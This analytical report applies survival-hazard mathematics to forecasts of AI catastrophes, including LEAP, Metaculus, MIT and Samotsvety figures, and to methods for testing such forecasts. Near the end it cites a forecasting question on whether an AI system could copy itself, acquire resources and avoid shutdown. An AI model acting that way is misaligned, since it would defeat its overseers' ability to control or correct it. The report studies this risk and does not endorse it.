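After four years without an event, the chance of one in the fifth year is 2.8 percent, compared with 16.7 percent under Laplace's rule. The chance of at least one event in the ten years after those four is 11 percent, compared with 67 percent under Laplace's rule (own calculations).

With a different starting weight P on "never", the effective hazard is (1 − P)/((n + 2)(nP + 1)). Wagenmakers and colleagues note that Haldane printed this formula with 1 in place of 1 − P, so his version gives the event some chance even for someone who is certain it won't happen. The table (own calculation, in percent) uses the corrected formula.

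| Starting weight on "never" | Effective hazard after 4 quiet years | Effective hazard after 50 quiet years | "Never" after 50 quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.7 | 1.9 | 0 |
| 1 | 15.9 | 1.3 | 34 |
| 10 | 10.7 | 0.3 | 85 |
| 50 | 2.8 | 0.04 | 98 |

A starting weight of 10 percent grows to 85 percent because the alternative, Laplace's uniform spread, is so pessimistic that a few quiet years make much of it implausible. Someone who starts with 40 percent on "never" and uses the uniform spread for the rest reaches 93 percent after 20 quiet years, whereas the forecaster who expected 5 percent a year reached only 65 percent (own calculation).

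Wagenmakers and colleagues make the alternative to "never" milder by replacing the uniform spread with one that gives more weight to small hazards. A number α controls how much more, and n quiet periods then favour "never" by n/α + 1 to one. With α = 20, the alternative starts with an average hazard of about 5 percent, and 20 quiet years only double the odds of "never" instead of multiplying them by 21. A forecaster arguing from a quiet record to "never" should first check that her alternative was believable.

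Haldane's hazards are the same as those in the earlier example of a finite sum, where the underlying hazard itself fell from 1/4 to 1/9 to 1/16. A forecaster who is learning about a fixed hazard and one who knows that the hazard is falling therefore give the same probability for every date of the first event. Their forecasts differ only after the event has happened. If it happens in the fifth year, the first forecaster rules out "never" and gives a second event in the sixth year a chance of 2/7, or 29 percent. The second forecaster still gives 1/49, or 2 percent (own calculations).

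### Uncertainty about the shape of the curve

A forecaster may also be unsure how the hazard changes over time. Sepulveda-Jimenez (2026) estimates the chance that civilisation will suffer an unrecoverable collapse within 1,000 years under three hazard structures. The first is a time of perils. The second is a Markov chain, in which civilisation moves through stages towards collapse and several dangers compete. In the third, the hazard depends on how AI capability and governance develop. He fits all three to forecasts of extinction by 2100 from a large forecasting tournament. The median chance of collapse ranges from about 1 percent to about 49 percent, and he attributes almost all of this gap to the choice of structure.

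The paper does not seem to have appeared in a journal or gone through peer review, so its specific percentages deserve little weight. But simple arithmetic supports its main point. Every curve in the table (own calculation, in percent) has the same constant hazard of about 0.14 percent a year for the first 75 years, which gives a 10 percent chance of collapse in that time.

| What happens to the hazard after 75 years | Chance within 1,000 years | Chance within a million years |
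|---|---|---|
| Drops to zero | 10 | 10 |
| Drops to 0.01 percent a year and stays there | 18 | almost 100 |
| Halves every 75 years | 19 | 19 |
| Stays the same | 75 | almost 100 |
| Doubles every 75 years | almost 100 | almost 100 |

The second and third curves nearly agree for a thousand years and then diverge completely. The forum comment *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?* makes the same observation about the permanent risk floor in a time-of-perils model. That floor, 1 in 10,000 a year, leaves only about a 10^−43 chance of surviving another million years.

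A forecaster can give each curve a weight and average the survival probabilities, as she does with unknown constant hazards. But she can't learn the weights from a quiet record. All five curves give the same chance of 75 quiet years, so observing that many would leave her weights unchanged. She would need evidence about causes, such as whether safety methods that work on one generation of AI also work on the next.

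The shape of the hazard matters over short horizons too. In Gan's takeoff, where most of the danger comes at the end, the chance of catastrophe in the first 15 months was 29 percent. If the same total hazard were spread evenly, it would be 69 percent (own calculation). A government would learn much more from 15 quiet months if the hazard were spread evenly, and it would face far less danger in the remaining three.

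### Intervals instead of single numbers

Every method so far gives one probability per period, which may suggest more knowledge than the forecaster has. The forecaster could give a range instead. *Direct Nonparametric Predictive Inference Classification Trees* (2021) explains that imprecise probability assigns each event a lower and an upper probability, and that an ordinary probability is the special case where the two are equal.

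The statistician Peter Walley proposed a model of this kind in 1996. The forecaster chooses a number s, which sets how much evidence it takes to move her. She then considers every prior of that strength, whatever its starting hazard t between 0 and 1. After n quiet periods, each prior gives a hazard of:

s × t/(n + s)

Laplace's rule is the member with s = 2 and t = 1/2. Across the set, the probability ranges from 0, when t is close to 0, to s/(n + s), when t is close to 1. With s = 1, the range is 0 to 20 percent after four years without the event and 0 to 2 percent after 50.

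The lower end stays the same through quiet periods because the priors that produce it already put the chance of an event at or near zero. Only an event can raise it. This seems right for a first event, since a quiet record can show that the danger isn't large but not that it exists. If an event happened in the fifth year, the range for the sixth would be 17 to 33 percent (own calculation with s = 1).

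With s = 1, the upper end for a stretch of m periods is m/(n + m), which is Gott's formula, so it doesn't depend on the unit of time (own derivation). After four quiet years, the range for the next ten years is 0 to 71 percent, which is not very informative.

The same bound applies to the size of incidents. *Imprecise Dirichlet Process with application to the hypothesis test on the probability* (2014) extends Walley's model to measured quantities and derives the range 0 to 1/(n + 1) for a value beyond any seen so far, again with s = 1. If none of 99 AI incidents killed 50 people, the chance that the next one will is between 0 and 1 percent. This range requires no assumption about how quickly very large incidents become rarer, but it does assume the next incident is similar in kind to the earlier ones.

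Suppose a safety rule costs $10 million a year and would prevent an accident that does $1 billion of damage. If only money counts, the rule is worth having when the hazard is above 1 percent. For about a century, Walley's range with s = 1 contains values on both sides of 1 percent, and a cautious government could act on the upper end and keep the rule. After that, the whole range lies below 1 percent, so the rule costs too much under every prior in the set. Because the lower end is always zero, the range alone can never show that the rule is worth its cost under every prior.

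To get such a result, the forecaster has to supply some knowledge. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) reaches this conclusion for failures that disable several parts of a system at once. Such failures are rare, and many of the counts are zero. With s = 2 and no other information, Walley's model reacted too strongly to those zeros. The paper recommends that experts set limits on the starting hazard and give a range for s.

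Suppose experts put the starting hazard between 2 and 10 percent a year and s between 5 and 50. After four quiet years, the hazard is between 1.1 and 9.3 percent, and every value in that range supports the safety rule. After 20 quiet years, it is between 0.4 and 7.1 percent, and only some of those values support the rule (own calculations). The upper end is then 18 times the lower end, up from five times at the start, because the experts disagree about how much a quiet record should count. A range is more useful to a government than a single figure of, say, 3 percent, because it shows whether the government's decision depends on that disagreement.

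### Whether governments should use such numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should ignore estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction, though they don't object to such forecasts as an academic exercise. A government that restricts people's freedom, for example by banning the open release of AI models, has to justify this to the people affected. Narayanan and Kapoor see only three ways to justify a probability. It can rest on past cases, but nothing resembles extinction by AI closely enough. It can follow from a reliable model, as it does for asteroids, whose physics we understand, but no such model exists for AI. Or it can be a forecaster's judgement, but judgements vary enormously. In a 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts gave at least 12 percent for extinction by 2100,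 while the median for forecasters with strong track records was 0.38 percent.

A track record doesn't settle whom to trust, because it gives little evidence of how well someone forecasts rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1 percent. They calculate that, under a common logarithmic scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts from each to show with 95 percent confidence that the first is better.

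That number is so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck in the questions outweighs the difference in skill. If both answer the same questions, about 100,000 are enough. If all the questions concern events with a true chance below 1 percent, about 1,100 are enough (own calculations), which is a lot but feasible. Even then, skill at forecasting other rare events may not carry over to AI.

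Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that forecasts of extinction are too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to study or forecast it. This is plausible. In a footnote, they add that scoring rules reward forecasters for reporting the mean of their uncertainty, whereas the median may be closer to what they believe. This is less convincing, because the mean is the right number to report for the chance of a single event, as the two-world example against Bates shows.

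The best reply comes from a reader of their essay, who points out that uncertainty means the risk could be high as well as low. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and they say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. But the second claim is also a judgement about probabilities that nobody can check. And if the estimates are unreliable, a policy should also make sense if the risk is high. A government that rejects the $10 million rule acts as if the hazard were below 1 percent, whether or not it has estimated the hazard.

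The problem also arises outside AI. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, Beard, Rowe and Fox collected 67 numerical claims about 13 kinds of existential hazard and compared the merits of the methods behind them. Some methods are better than others, and a government can ask which one a forecaster used.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) takes a middle position, arguing that a single probability can inform a decision if the forecaster states its time horizon, the evidence, the assumptions about how people will use AI, and exactly what counts as the event. When researchers can't give a precise figure, they can still look for policies that work under all plausible conditions. Narayanan and Kapoor want much the same thing, so the dispute is over which conditions are plausible, and the two sides still disagree widely about extinction.

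Their case is weaker for smaller first events. They acknowledge that the lack of comparable cases is a matter of degree. An accident with 50 deaths resembles many past accidents in aviation, medicine and industry, and since they wrote, companies have begun to publish reports of incidents in which AI agents broke into real systems. Although a government has no evidence on how often such agents end civilisations, it has some on how often they fail, which it can use when deciding whether to require better controls on them.

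## What published forecasts imply about the hazard

Forecasters usually publish the chance that an event will happen by a certain date, rather than its hazard. If they do this for several dates, we can calculate the average hazard between consecutive dates and see whether they expect it to fall.

### From two probabilities to a hazard

Because survival is the exponential of minus the cumulative hazard, the hazard that builds up between two dates is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two survival probabilities. Dividing by the number of years gives a yearly average:

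average hazard per year = ln(S₁/S₂) / (t₂ − t₁)

Suppose a forecaster gives a disaster a 10 percent chance by 2030 and a 28 percent chance by 2040. The chance of no disaster falls from 90 percent by 2030 to 72 percent by 2040. The natural logarithm of 90/72 is 0.223, so the hazard averages 2.2 percent a year over the decade (own calculation). Subtracting 10 from 28 and dividing by ten gives only 1.8 percent a year, because that method leaves out the chance that the first disaster has already happened.

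### Catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity

The most detailed recent figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). It reports the ninth survey of LEAP, a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good forecasting record). The survey ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and also included members of the public. One question was about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, in which more than 10 percent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die by its end.

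The panel answered for different scenarios of AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The table gives the median expert's answers and the hazards they imply, in percent. The hazards are this report's own calculations, counted from the survey or the previous date.

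| By the end of | Slow: chance | Slow: hazard per year | Rapid: chance | Rapid: hazard per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.22 |
| 2050 | 1 | 0.05 | 5 | 0.21 |
| 2100 | 2 | 0.02 | 10 | 0.11 |

With rapid progress, the hazard stays at about 0.2 percent a year until 2050 and then halves. Even 0.2 percent a year is far below the AI Futures Project's example of a 75 percent chance of catastrophe within 18 months. The halving depends on one round number, the 10 percent answer for 2100. An expert who kept the hazard at 0.2 percent after 2050 would have answered 14 percent (own calculation).

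The rapid-progress figures fit a chance that falls only because nothing has happened yet. Suppose a forecaster believes the hazard is constant but doesn't know its size, and describes her uncertainty with a gamma distribution with a = 0.08 and b = 27.5 years. She would give chances of 1.2, 5 and 10 percent for the three dates (own calculation), almost the same as the panel's medians. But someone who expects the danger itself to shrink after 2050 could give the same answers, so we can't tell from the numbers alone which view the experts hold.

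The slow-progress figures are more informative because they show the hazard more than doubling after 2030 before falling back. A forecaster who thinks the hazard is constant but is unsure of its level can only lower her estimate after years without an event, so she would not predict this rise. Someone who gives these answers must expect the hazard itself to grow for a while, presumably because AI keeps improving after 2030.

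An earlier tournament produced the same pattern of a hazard that rises and then falls. From June to October 2022, the institute collected forecasts from 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, which Rose Hadshar later helped it write up. The experts' median chances of the same kind of catastrophe were 0.35 percent by 2030, 5 percent by 2050 and 12 percent by 2100. These imply a yearly hazard of 0.04 percent until 2030, 0.24 percent from 2030 to 2050 and 0.15 percent from 2050 to 2100. The superforecasters' chances were far lower (0.01, 0.73 and 2.13 percent), but their implied hazard also rises and then falls (own calculations).

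These averages don't show how the hazard changes between forecast dates. In the rapid world, the 4 percentage points of risk between 2030 and 2050 could be spread evenly, or they could all fall in the first five years, with a hazard of 0.8 percent a year and then zero for the next fifteen (own calculation). The second pattern would be a time of perils, and the panel's three dates are too far apart to rule it out.

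The experts seem to think that slow progress reduces the danger rather than just postponing it. If it only postponed the danger, the hazard in the slow world should eventually catch up with the hazard in the rapid world, but after 2050 it is still about a fifth as high. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves society and governments less time to adapt. This view is closer to Gan's model, in which safety research needs time, than to Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simplest model, in which getting through a dangerous period faster improves the odds of survival.

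Metaculus users expect a much clearer decline. Metaculus' *If there is an artificial intelligence catastrophe this century, when will it happen* (2019) had a median date of June 2036 from 161 forecasters, with a quarter of the probability before August 2029 and a quarter after January 2051. These dates assume that a catastrophe happens, so calculating the hazard also requires the chance of one. In October 2024, Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* was shown with a 30 percent chance that, at some point before 2100, the human population will fall by at least a tenth within five years. In mid-2026, Metaculus showed a 25 percent chance that a global catastrophe, if one occurs, will be due to AI. Multiplying the two gives a 7.5 percent chance of an AI catastrophe before 2100.

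The implied hazard is then 0.28 percent a year from 2029 to 2036, 0.13 percent from 2036 to 2051 and 0.04 percent for the rest of the century (own calculation). A total other than 7.5 percent would change all three figures by about the same factor, so the hazard would still fall about sevenfold. Forecasts on Metaculus' *If humanity goes extinct due to an AI catastrophe before 2300* (2022), which asks for the date of the final death, follow a similar pattern. The 71 forecasters put the median in February 2046, so half of the probability falls within about twenty years and the other half is spread over more than 250.

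The Metaculus total for this century lies between LEAP's slow and rapid figures, but the Metaculus forecast puts far more of the risk in the early years. This could reflect learning from years without the event or a belief that the world will become safer. However, some of the forecasts may be old, because the date question has been open since 2019.

### What medians and scenarios can hide

The LEAP hazards combine the median answer for one date with the median answer for another, and these may come from different people. Imagine a panel of three (own example, in percent):

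| | Chance by 2030 | Chance by 2050 | Hazard until 2030 | Hazard from 2030 to 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 4 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Ben | 0.1 | 10 | 0.02 | 0.52 |
| Cara | 1 | 1.5 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| Medians | 1 | 5 | 0.22 | 0.21 |

Nobody on this panel expects a steady hazard, even though the medians imply one and exactly match those of the rapid world. Ann and Cara expect the hazard to fall sharply after 2030, and Ben expects it to rise sharply. To find out how many real panellists expect a falling hazard, we would have to convert each person's answers into hazards separately and count those that fall.

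Averaging the three people's probabilities avoids part of this problem, because one person could consistently hold the average as a forecast. But the hazard implied by the average can fall even if each person expects a constant hazard, for the same reason as in the three-hazard example.

The figures are also conditional on a scenario, so a government that wants a single forecast has to weight the scenarios. LEAP has asked its members to predict what share of the panel will choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for actual progress. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a forum post, objects that LEAP treated these shares as probabilities. Someone certain that progress will be moderate may still expect a fifth of the panel to call it rapid. The LEAP team corrected its wording but maintained that its main findings were unaffected. Given this objection, the shares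 are not suitable weights for averaging the hazards in the rapid and slow columns.

### The first disaster with 50 deaths

The threshold for LEAP's smaller event is only 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this event a 62 percent chance by the end of 2050, the median superforecaster 70 percent and the public 35 percent. Assuming the event happens, experts and superforecasters gave a 25 percent chance that it happens by 2031 and a 50 percent chance that it happens by 2035.

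We must multiply these conditional chances by the chance that the event happens at all. The experts put that chance at 62 percent, so a quarter of it gives 15.5 percent by 2031 and half gives 31 percent by 2035. Without this step, the forecasts would imply that the event is certain by 2050. We calculated the percentages in the table, treating each date as the end of the year.

| Period | Experts: chance by its end | Experts: hazard per year | Superforecasters: chance by its end | Superforecasters: hazard per year |
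|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 to 2031 | 16 | 3.0 | 18 | 3.5 |
| 2032 to 2035 | 31 | 5.1 | 35 | 6.0 |
| 2036 to 2050 | 62 | 4.0 | 70 | 5.2 |

The hazard rises in the early 2030s and later falls a little, but for both groups it ends above where it started. The experts' first-event probability falls much more steeply, from 3.9 percentage points a year between 2032 and 2035 to 2.1 points a year afterwards, so looking only at the dates would exaggerate the decline in the hazard.

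How far the hazard later falls depends on how the experts understood the question. If they gave dates assuming that the event happens eventually, possibly after 2050, and put the chance of that at 80 percent, the three hazards would be 4.0, 7.2 and 3.0 percent (own calculation). The hazard would still rise in the early 2030s, but it would end below its starting value.

These numbers best fit a chance per period that holds steady or rises. Forecasters most often expected the event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted military systems. They cited transport accidents and deliberate use of AI as a weapon less often. Their reasons also suggest a steady or rising chance, because the danger from infrastructure grows as operators connect AI to more of it, even if each system becomes more reliable.

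In 2022, the superforecasters were much less worried than the experts about a catastrophe, but in 2026 they gave the smaller event a higher chance than the experts did. The two groups may disagree more about how bad an AI disaster can get than about whether one will happen. Some LEAP forecasters thought that smaller disasters would lead governments to impose protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. If they are right, a first event with 50 deaths would lower the hazard of a much larger one.

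The panel also thinks governments may act without waiting for such a disaster. The median expert and superforecaster gave a 50 percent chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The experts' chance of a 50-death event by then is about 13 percent (own calculation). The experts' implied hazard still rises after 2031, presumably because they expect growing capability or use to outweigh any restrictions. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, but this did not count as restricting an initial release because the models were already public.

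Metaculus forecasts imply higher hazards. In October 2025, Metaculus showed an 80 percent chance of a malfunction causing 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage before 2032. This implies a rate of 26 percent a year, or a 23 percent chance in each year. The 40 percent chance of a malfunction causing 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage implies a rate of about 8 percent a year (own calculations).

The second figure is hard to reconcile with LEAP's forecast. Any malfunction that kills 1,000 people or does $200 billion of damage should also pass LEAP's lower threshold. Yet Metaculus users gave the more severe event a 40 percent chance by the end of 2031, while LEAP's experts gave the less severe one about 16 percent. The LEAP figure deserves more weight because only 41 people had answered the Metaculus question.

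The Metaculus forecast had also risen, although a period without such an event should have lowered it. An earlier copy of the same question, *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*, showed 25 percent from 36 forecasters, and Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, quoted the same percentage in 2024. If the forecasters had kept their hazard constant, the shorter time left would have lowered the chance to about 21 percent by October 2025. Instead it rose to 40 percent, which implies a hazard more than twice as high (own calculations, counting from mid-2024). The forecasters may have reacted to more capable AI, but with so few of them, a handful of newcomers could have moved the median that far.

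### Why one expert panel gives much higher numbers

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts by MIT and other institutions, held in three rounds between September and November 2025. After each round, the experts saw one another's anonymous answers and reasons and could revise their own. They judged 24 kinds of AI risk over a five-year horizon. The worst level of harm, "catastrophic", covered outcomes such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy.

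If organisations and governments took no extra precautions against AI risks, the average forecast chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities was 21.5 percent (95 percent confidence interval 16.9 to 26.4). The average was 21.0 percent for weapons and cyberattacks, and at least 10 percent for 18 of the 24 risks. The figure for dangerous capabilities implies an average hazard of 4.8 percent a year, compared with 3.0 percent for LEAP's 50-death event over a similar period (own calculation).

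Several differences push the MIT figures up. Saeri and colleagues report means, which a few very high estimates can raise a lot. If nine experts say 10 percent and one says 90, the mean is 18 percent but the median is 10. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk, and they rated only risks within their own specialities. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who study a danger tend to rate extreme outcomes as more likely than good forecasters do. The panel also counted harms such as authoritarian lock-in, which LEAP's event leaves out.

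The MIT question doesn't require a single event either. MIT FutureTech's *Severity likelihood heatmap* reports how likely experts thought a given risk was to cause each level of harm over five years, so an expert could add up many separate losses. LEAP's median expert expects Americans to report $25 billion of losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2026 and $35 billion in 2028, even if AI progress is slow. At that pace, cumulative losses would pass $100 billion in 2029 (own calculation). AI would account for only part of them, but losses that build up gradually have no first event to forecast.

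We also cannot combine the 24 risks into one hazard for any AI catastrophe, because Saeri and colleagues did not ask about the combined chance and expect the outcomes to be correlated. Eighteen independent risks of 10 percent each would give an 85 percent chance of at least one catastrophe, but if all 18 always occurred together, the chance would be 10 percent (own calculation).

The study covers a single five-year horizon, so it can't show whether the experts expect the hazard to rise or fall. The experts estimated that practical, cost-effective measures by governments and companies would cut the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities from 21.5 to about 12 percent, which roughly halves the hazard. This supports the view that the danger can shrink, but only if people act. Some panellists doubted that it would ever go away. One called cyberattacks "a permanent fixture", and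 others pointed to companies racing to be first.

Samotsvety's 2024 forecasts are lower, and the reasons are easier to follow. Six members gave chances from 1 to 40 percent that AI would directly kill more than a million people in at least one of the next ten years. The group combined these using the geometric mean of the odds and published a figure of about 10 percent, or about 1 percent a year. The plain average of the six answers is 17 percent (own calculation), which is a better summary for someone who trusts the members equally.

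One member put the chance of superintelligence within ten years at about 40 percent. They thought a million deaths were 70 percent likely if it arrived, counting wars fought with AI, and 20 percent likely if it didn't. Together these give a 40 percent chance of a million deaths. For this forecaster, the hazard in any year depends mainly on whether superintelligence has arrived, so years without such an event before it arrives would be little reason to expect the same afterward. Another member started from Metaculus figures, including the 25 percent above, so agreement between the two groups is weaker evidence than if they had worked independently.

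## How a forecast of a first event can be tested

Weather forecasters earn trust by making thousands of rain forecasts that can be checked. A first event happens at most once, and for decades the only result may be that it hasn't happened yet. That result is still evidence about a forecaster, but its strength depends on how likely she said the event was to happen by then.

### Adding up the announced hazards

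Suppose a forecaster has announced a hazard h for each period, these hazards add up to H so far, and the event has not happened. If her hazards were right, the chance of seeing no event was at most exp(−H), because 1 − h is never larger than exp(−h). Ten years at 30 percent give H = 3 and a chance of at most 5 percent, so either she was too pessimistic or the absence of an event was luck. Ten years at 1 percent give H = 0.1 and a chance of about 90 percent, so the absence of an event is almost no evidence about whether her forecasts were right. The table (own calculation) adds some other forecasts.

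| Announced hazard | Total after 10 quiet years | Chance of 10 quiet years | Quiet years until the chance is 5% or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% every year | 3.0 | 2.8% | 9 |
| 10% every year | 1.0 | 35% | 29 |
| 1% every year | 0.1 | 90% | 299 |
| Laplace's rule, starting after 4 quiet years | 1.0 | 33% | 95 |
| 20%, falling by a tenth of its value every year | 1.3 | 25% | never |

The forecaster in the last row can never fail this test, because her hazards add up to only 2 and she gives "never" a 12 percent chance. The same is true of anyone whose hazards fall fast enough. Her forecast may be sensible, but anyone who doubts it will need evidence beyond the fact that the event hasn't happened.

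Published forecasts are also hard to refute by the absence of an event. LEAP's median expert gives a 62 percent chance of an accident with 50 deaths by the end of 2050, which leaves a 38 percent chance of no such accident by then.

The test still works if the forecaster revises her hazard every year, and a critic may check the total as often as he likes. If her hazards are right, the chance that the total ever reaches 3 before the event is at most 5 percent (own derivation). Yearly revision also helps with what Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, calls the "prevention paradox". A forecast of high risk may lead people to take precautions that then make the forecast look wrong. If she lowers her hazard once the precautions are in place, her total grows more slowly. This doesn't help with a forecast for 2040 that she made in 2026 and never changed.

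If the event happens, it tests the forecasters who gave low probabilities. Suppose a forecaster has announced 0.1 percent a year for ten years, for a total of 0.01. The expected total equals the probability of the event, so she gave it at most a 1 percent chance of happening in that time.

Comparing two forecasters is often more useful than testing one alone. Ten years without the event favour a forecaster who said 1 percent a year over one who said 30 percent by 32 to one, but they favour 0.1 percent over 1 percent by only 1.1 to one (own calculations). A decade without the event can therefore discredit the forecasters who gave the highest chances, but it does little to settle the dispute among the others.

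### Scoring a date

The logarithmic rule scores a forecast by the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Scores are negative, and those closer to zero are better. In the long run, a forecaster scores best by reporting the probabilities she believes.

If the event first happens in year n, the forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability she gave to that outcome. If it has not happened by the end of year n, her score is the logarithm of the probability she gave to its not happening by then. With yearly hazards of 10, 8 and 6 percent, she scores ln 0.050, or −3.0, if the event first happens in the third year, and ln 0.778, or −0.25, if three years pass without it (own calculation). Each score equals the sum of the scores she would get if we asked her every year whether the event would happen that year, so we can start scoring her before the event happens.

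Leaving out the events that have not happened yet would be a serious mistake. Suppose we follow 100 unrelated first events, each with a hazard of 10 percent a year. After five years, about 41 have happened, with an average wait of 2.8 years. Someone who looks only at those 41 will think that first events come quickly and credit the forecasters who said so, although the true average wait is ten years. To recover the hazard, we have to divide the 41 events by the total years spent waiting for all 100, which is about 410. This gives 10 percent a year (own calculation).

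Sempere raises a problem that no scoring rule removes. In a world with a 2 percent chance of a large catastrophe each year, the average wait is 50 years. Until the catastrophe comes, forecasters who say 2 percent have a worse record than those who say about zero.

Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who gives a catastrophe a small chance each year scores only slightly worse in quiet years than one who gives it almost none. After 49 quiet years, a forecaster who says 2 percent every year has scored −0.99, and one who says 0.01 percent has scored −0.005. Those quiet years are less than three times as likely under the second forecast as under the first. If the catastrophe happens in year 50, the totals become −4.9 and −9.2, and a forecaster who said exactly zero scores minus infinity. Many tournaments instead use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and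 the outcome, so lower is better. Over the same 50 years, the Brier penalties add up to 0.98 and 1.00, so the forecaster who said 2 percent gets almost no credit for seeing the danger (own calculations).

People may rank forecasters by score and ignore how much the scores differ. A funder who picks the top scorers after 20 years without the event will pick those who said the chance was "about zero", with hardly any evidence that they were right.

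### Many first events instead of one

A forecaster can be tested faster on many different first events than on one. For one event with a hazard of 1 percent a year, the total hazard reaches 3 after about 300 years without the event, but for a hundred such events it takes three years.

In *An in-progress experiment to test how Laplace’s rule of succession performs*, Sempere set up a test of this kind for Laplace's rule. He listed 206 open mathematical conjectures from Wikipedia, with the year each was first posed. He then applied the rule to each one, counting years as trials, and simulated how many of the conjectures mathematicians should settle.

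| Time from the start | 90% range | 98% range |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 6 to 16 | 4 to 18 |
| 5 years | 11 to 24 | 9 to 27 |
| 10 years | 23 to 40 | 20 to 43 |

If the count falls far outside the range, he will become more sceptical of using the rule in arbitrary fields. He will then try to repair it, for example by adding imaginary earlier trials until it fits the first three years, and check the repaired rule against the five- and ten-year counts. The list describes the conjectures that were open in November 2022, so the first check was due in late 2025, but his post gives no result.

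The three-year check is weak because even if Laplace's rule gave chances twice as high as the true ones, the count would still land in the 90 percent range almost half the time. After ten years, it would do so only about 5 percent of the time (own calculations, assuming that conjectures are resolved independently).

The conjectures may not be settled independently. A commenter on the post expects their rates to be correlated, which would make the experiment closer to a single draw than to 206 independent ones. A new proof technique could settle many of them at once. The same problem limits any such test for AI. If a hundred kinds of AI accident each have a 1 percent chance per year and are independent, the chance of three years without any accident is 5 percent. If they all happen together or not at all, it is 97 percent (own calculation).

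The rule could also pass the test for the wrong reason, as with Gott's heads of state. Its chances could be too high for young conjectures and too low for old ones, with the errors cancelling in the total. Sempere could check this by counting the two groups separately. A pass would also only show that the rule works for famous conjectures, on which mathematicians' effort changes slowly. It would be poor evidence about a technology that people started to use widely a few years ago.

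### Early signs

People want to test forecasts of the worst events without waiting for the outcome. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues therefore looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would bring opposing forecasters closer together. In April and May 2023 they recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The two groups disagreed about the chance of an existential catastrophe due to AI by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that lasts at least a million years.

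The participants read, argued and forecast for eight weeks. The median sceptic's forecast rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap.

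One of the best questions they found was whether METR or a similar group would discover, by 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair, with one member from each side, learning the answer should narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of roughly 5 percent.

Part of the explanation is that a forecaster's probability today has to equal the average of the probabilities she expects to hold later. A sceptic at 0.1 percent can therefore give herself at most a 10 percent chance of ever reaching 1 percent. She also can't expect her probability to move, on average, towards the other side's, because if she did, she should change it now.

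What she can expect is that the *other* side will move towards her. This requires that the two disagree about how the question will turn out, and that the answer would change the other person's mind. The medians show how little of this there was:

| | Chance of the METR finding | Catastrophe by 2100 if it happens | Catastrophe by 2100 if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 1% | 1% | 0.1% |
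| Concerned | 25% | 25% | 22.8% |

A concerned participant with these numbers expects the sceptic's forecast to end up at about 0.3 percent on average. The sceptic expects the concerned participant's forecast to fall by about half a percentage point (own calculations; the medians in the same row may come from different people). Both expected changes are tiny compared with the gap of more than 20 points between their forecasts.

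Better questions are logically possible. Rosenberg and colleagues imagine Alice, who gives extinction a 1 percent chance, and Bob, who gives it 40 percent. If both think extinction is very likely if AI transforms the economy by 2030 and very unlikely otherwise, finding out whether it does will settle nearly all of their disagreement. The real participants shared no such view of what earlier events would imply about extinction. They may also have interpreted the same question differently. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous may imagine an AI that resists a powerful government, while a sceptic may imagine a case that only technically meets the question's criteria.

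The two sides also disagree about timing. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30 percent chance and the concerned group a 40 percent chance to a broader set of terrible outcomes from AI, including a halving of the population. But the concerned group expected most of this risk before 2100, while the sceptics spread it more evenly. If the sceptics spread it perfectly evenly, they would give a chance of over 96 percent to a century without any such outcome (own calculation), so the few years to 2030 can hardly test their view.

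It isn't clear whether a smaller disaster should raise or lower a forecast. In a quick exercise, the median concerned participant put the chance of existential catastrophe at 37 percent if AI caused two incidents with growing death tolls by 2030, and at 23 percent if it didn't. In a longer exercise on a similar question, the corresponding figures were 17 and 23 percent. The direction may have reversed because people with more time to think gave more weight to how governments would respond. A forecaster who wants to use small incidents as a test should write down beforehand whether they would raise or lower her forecast.

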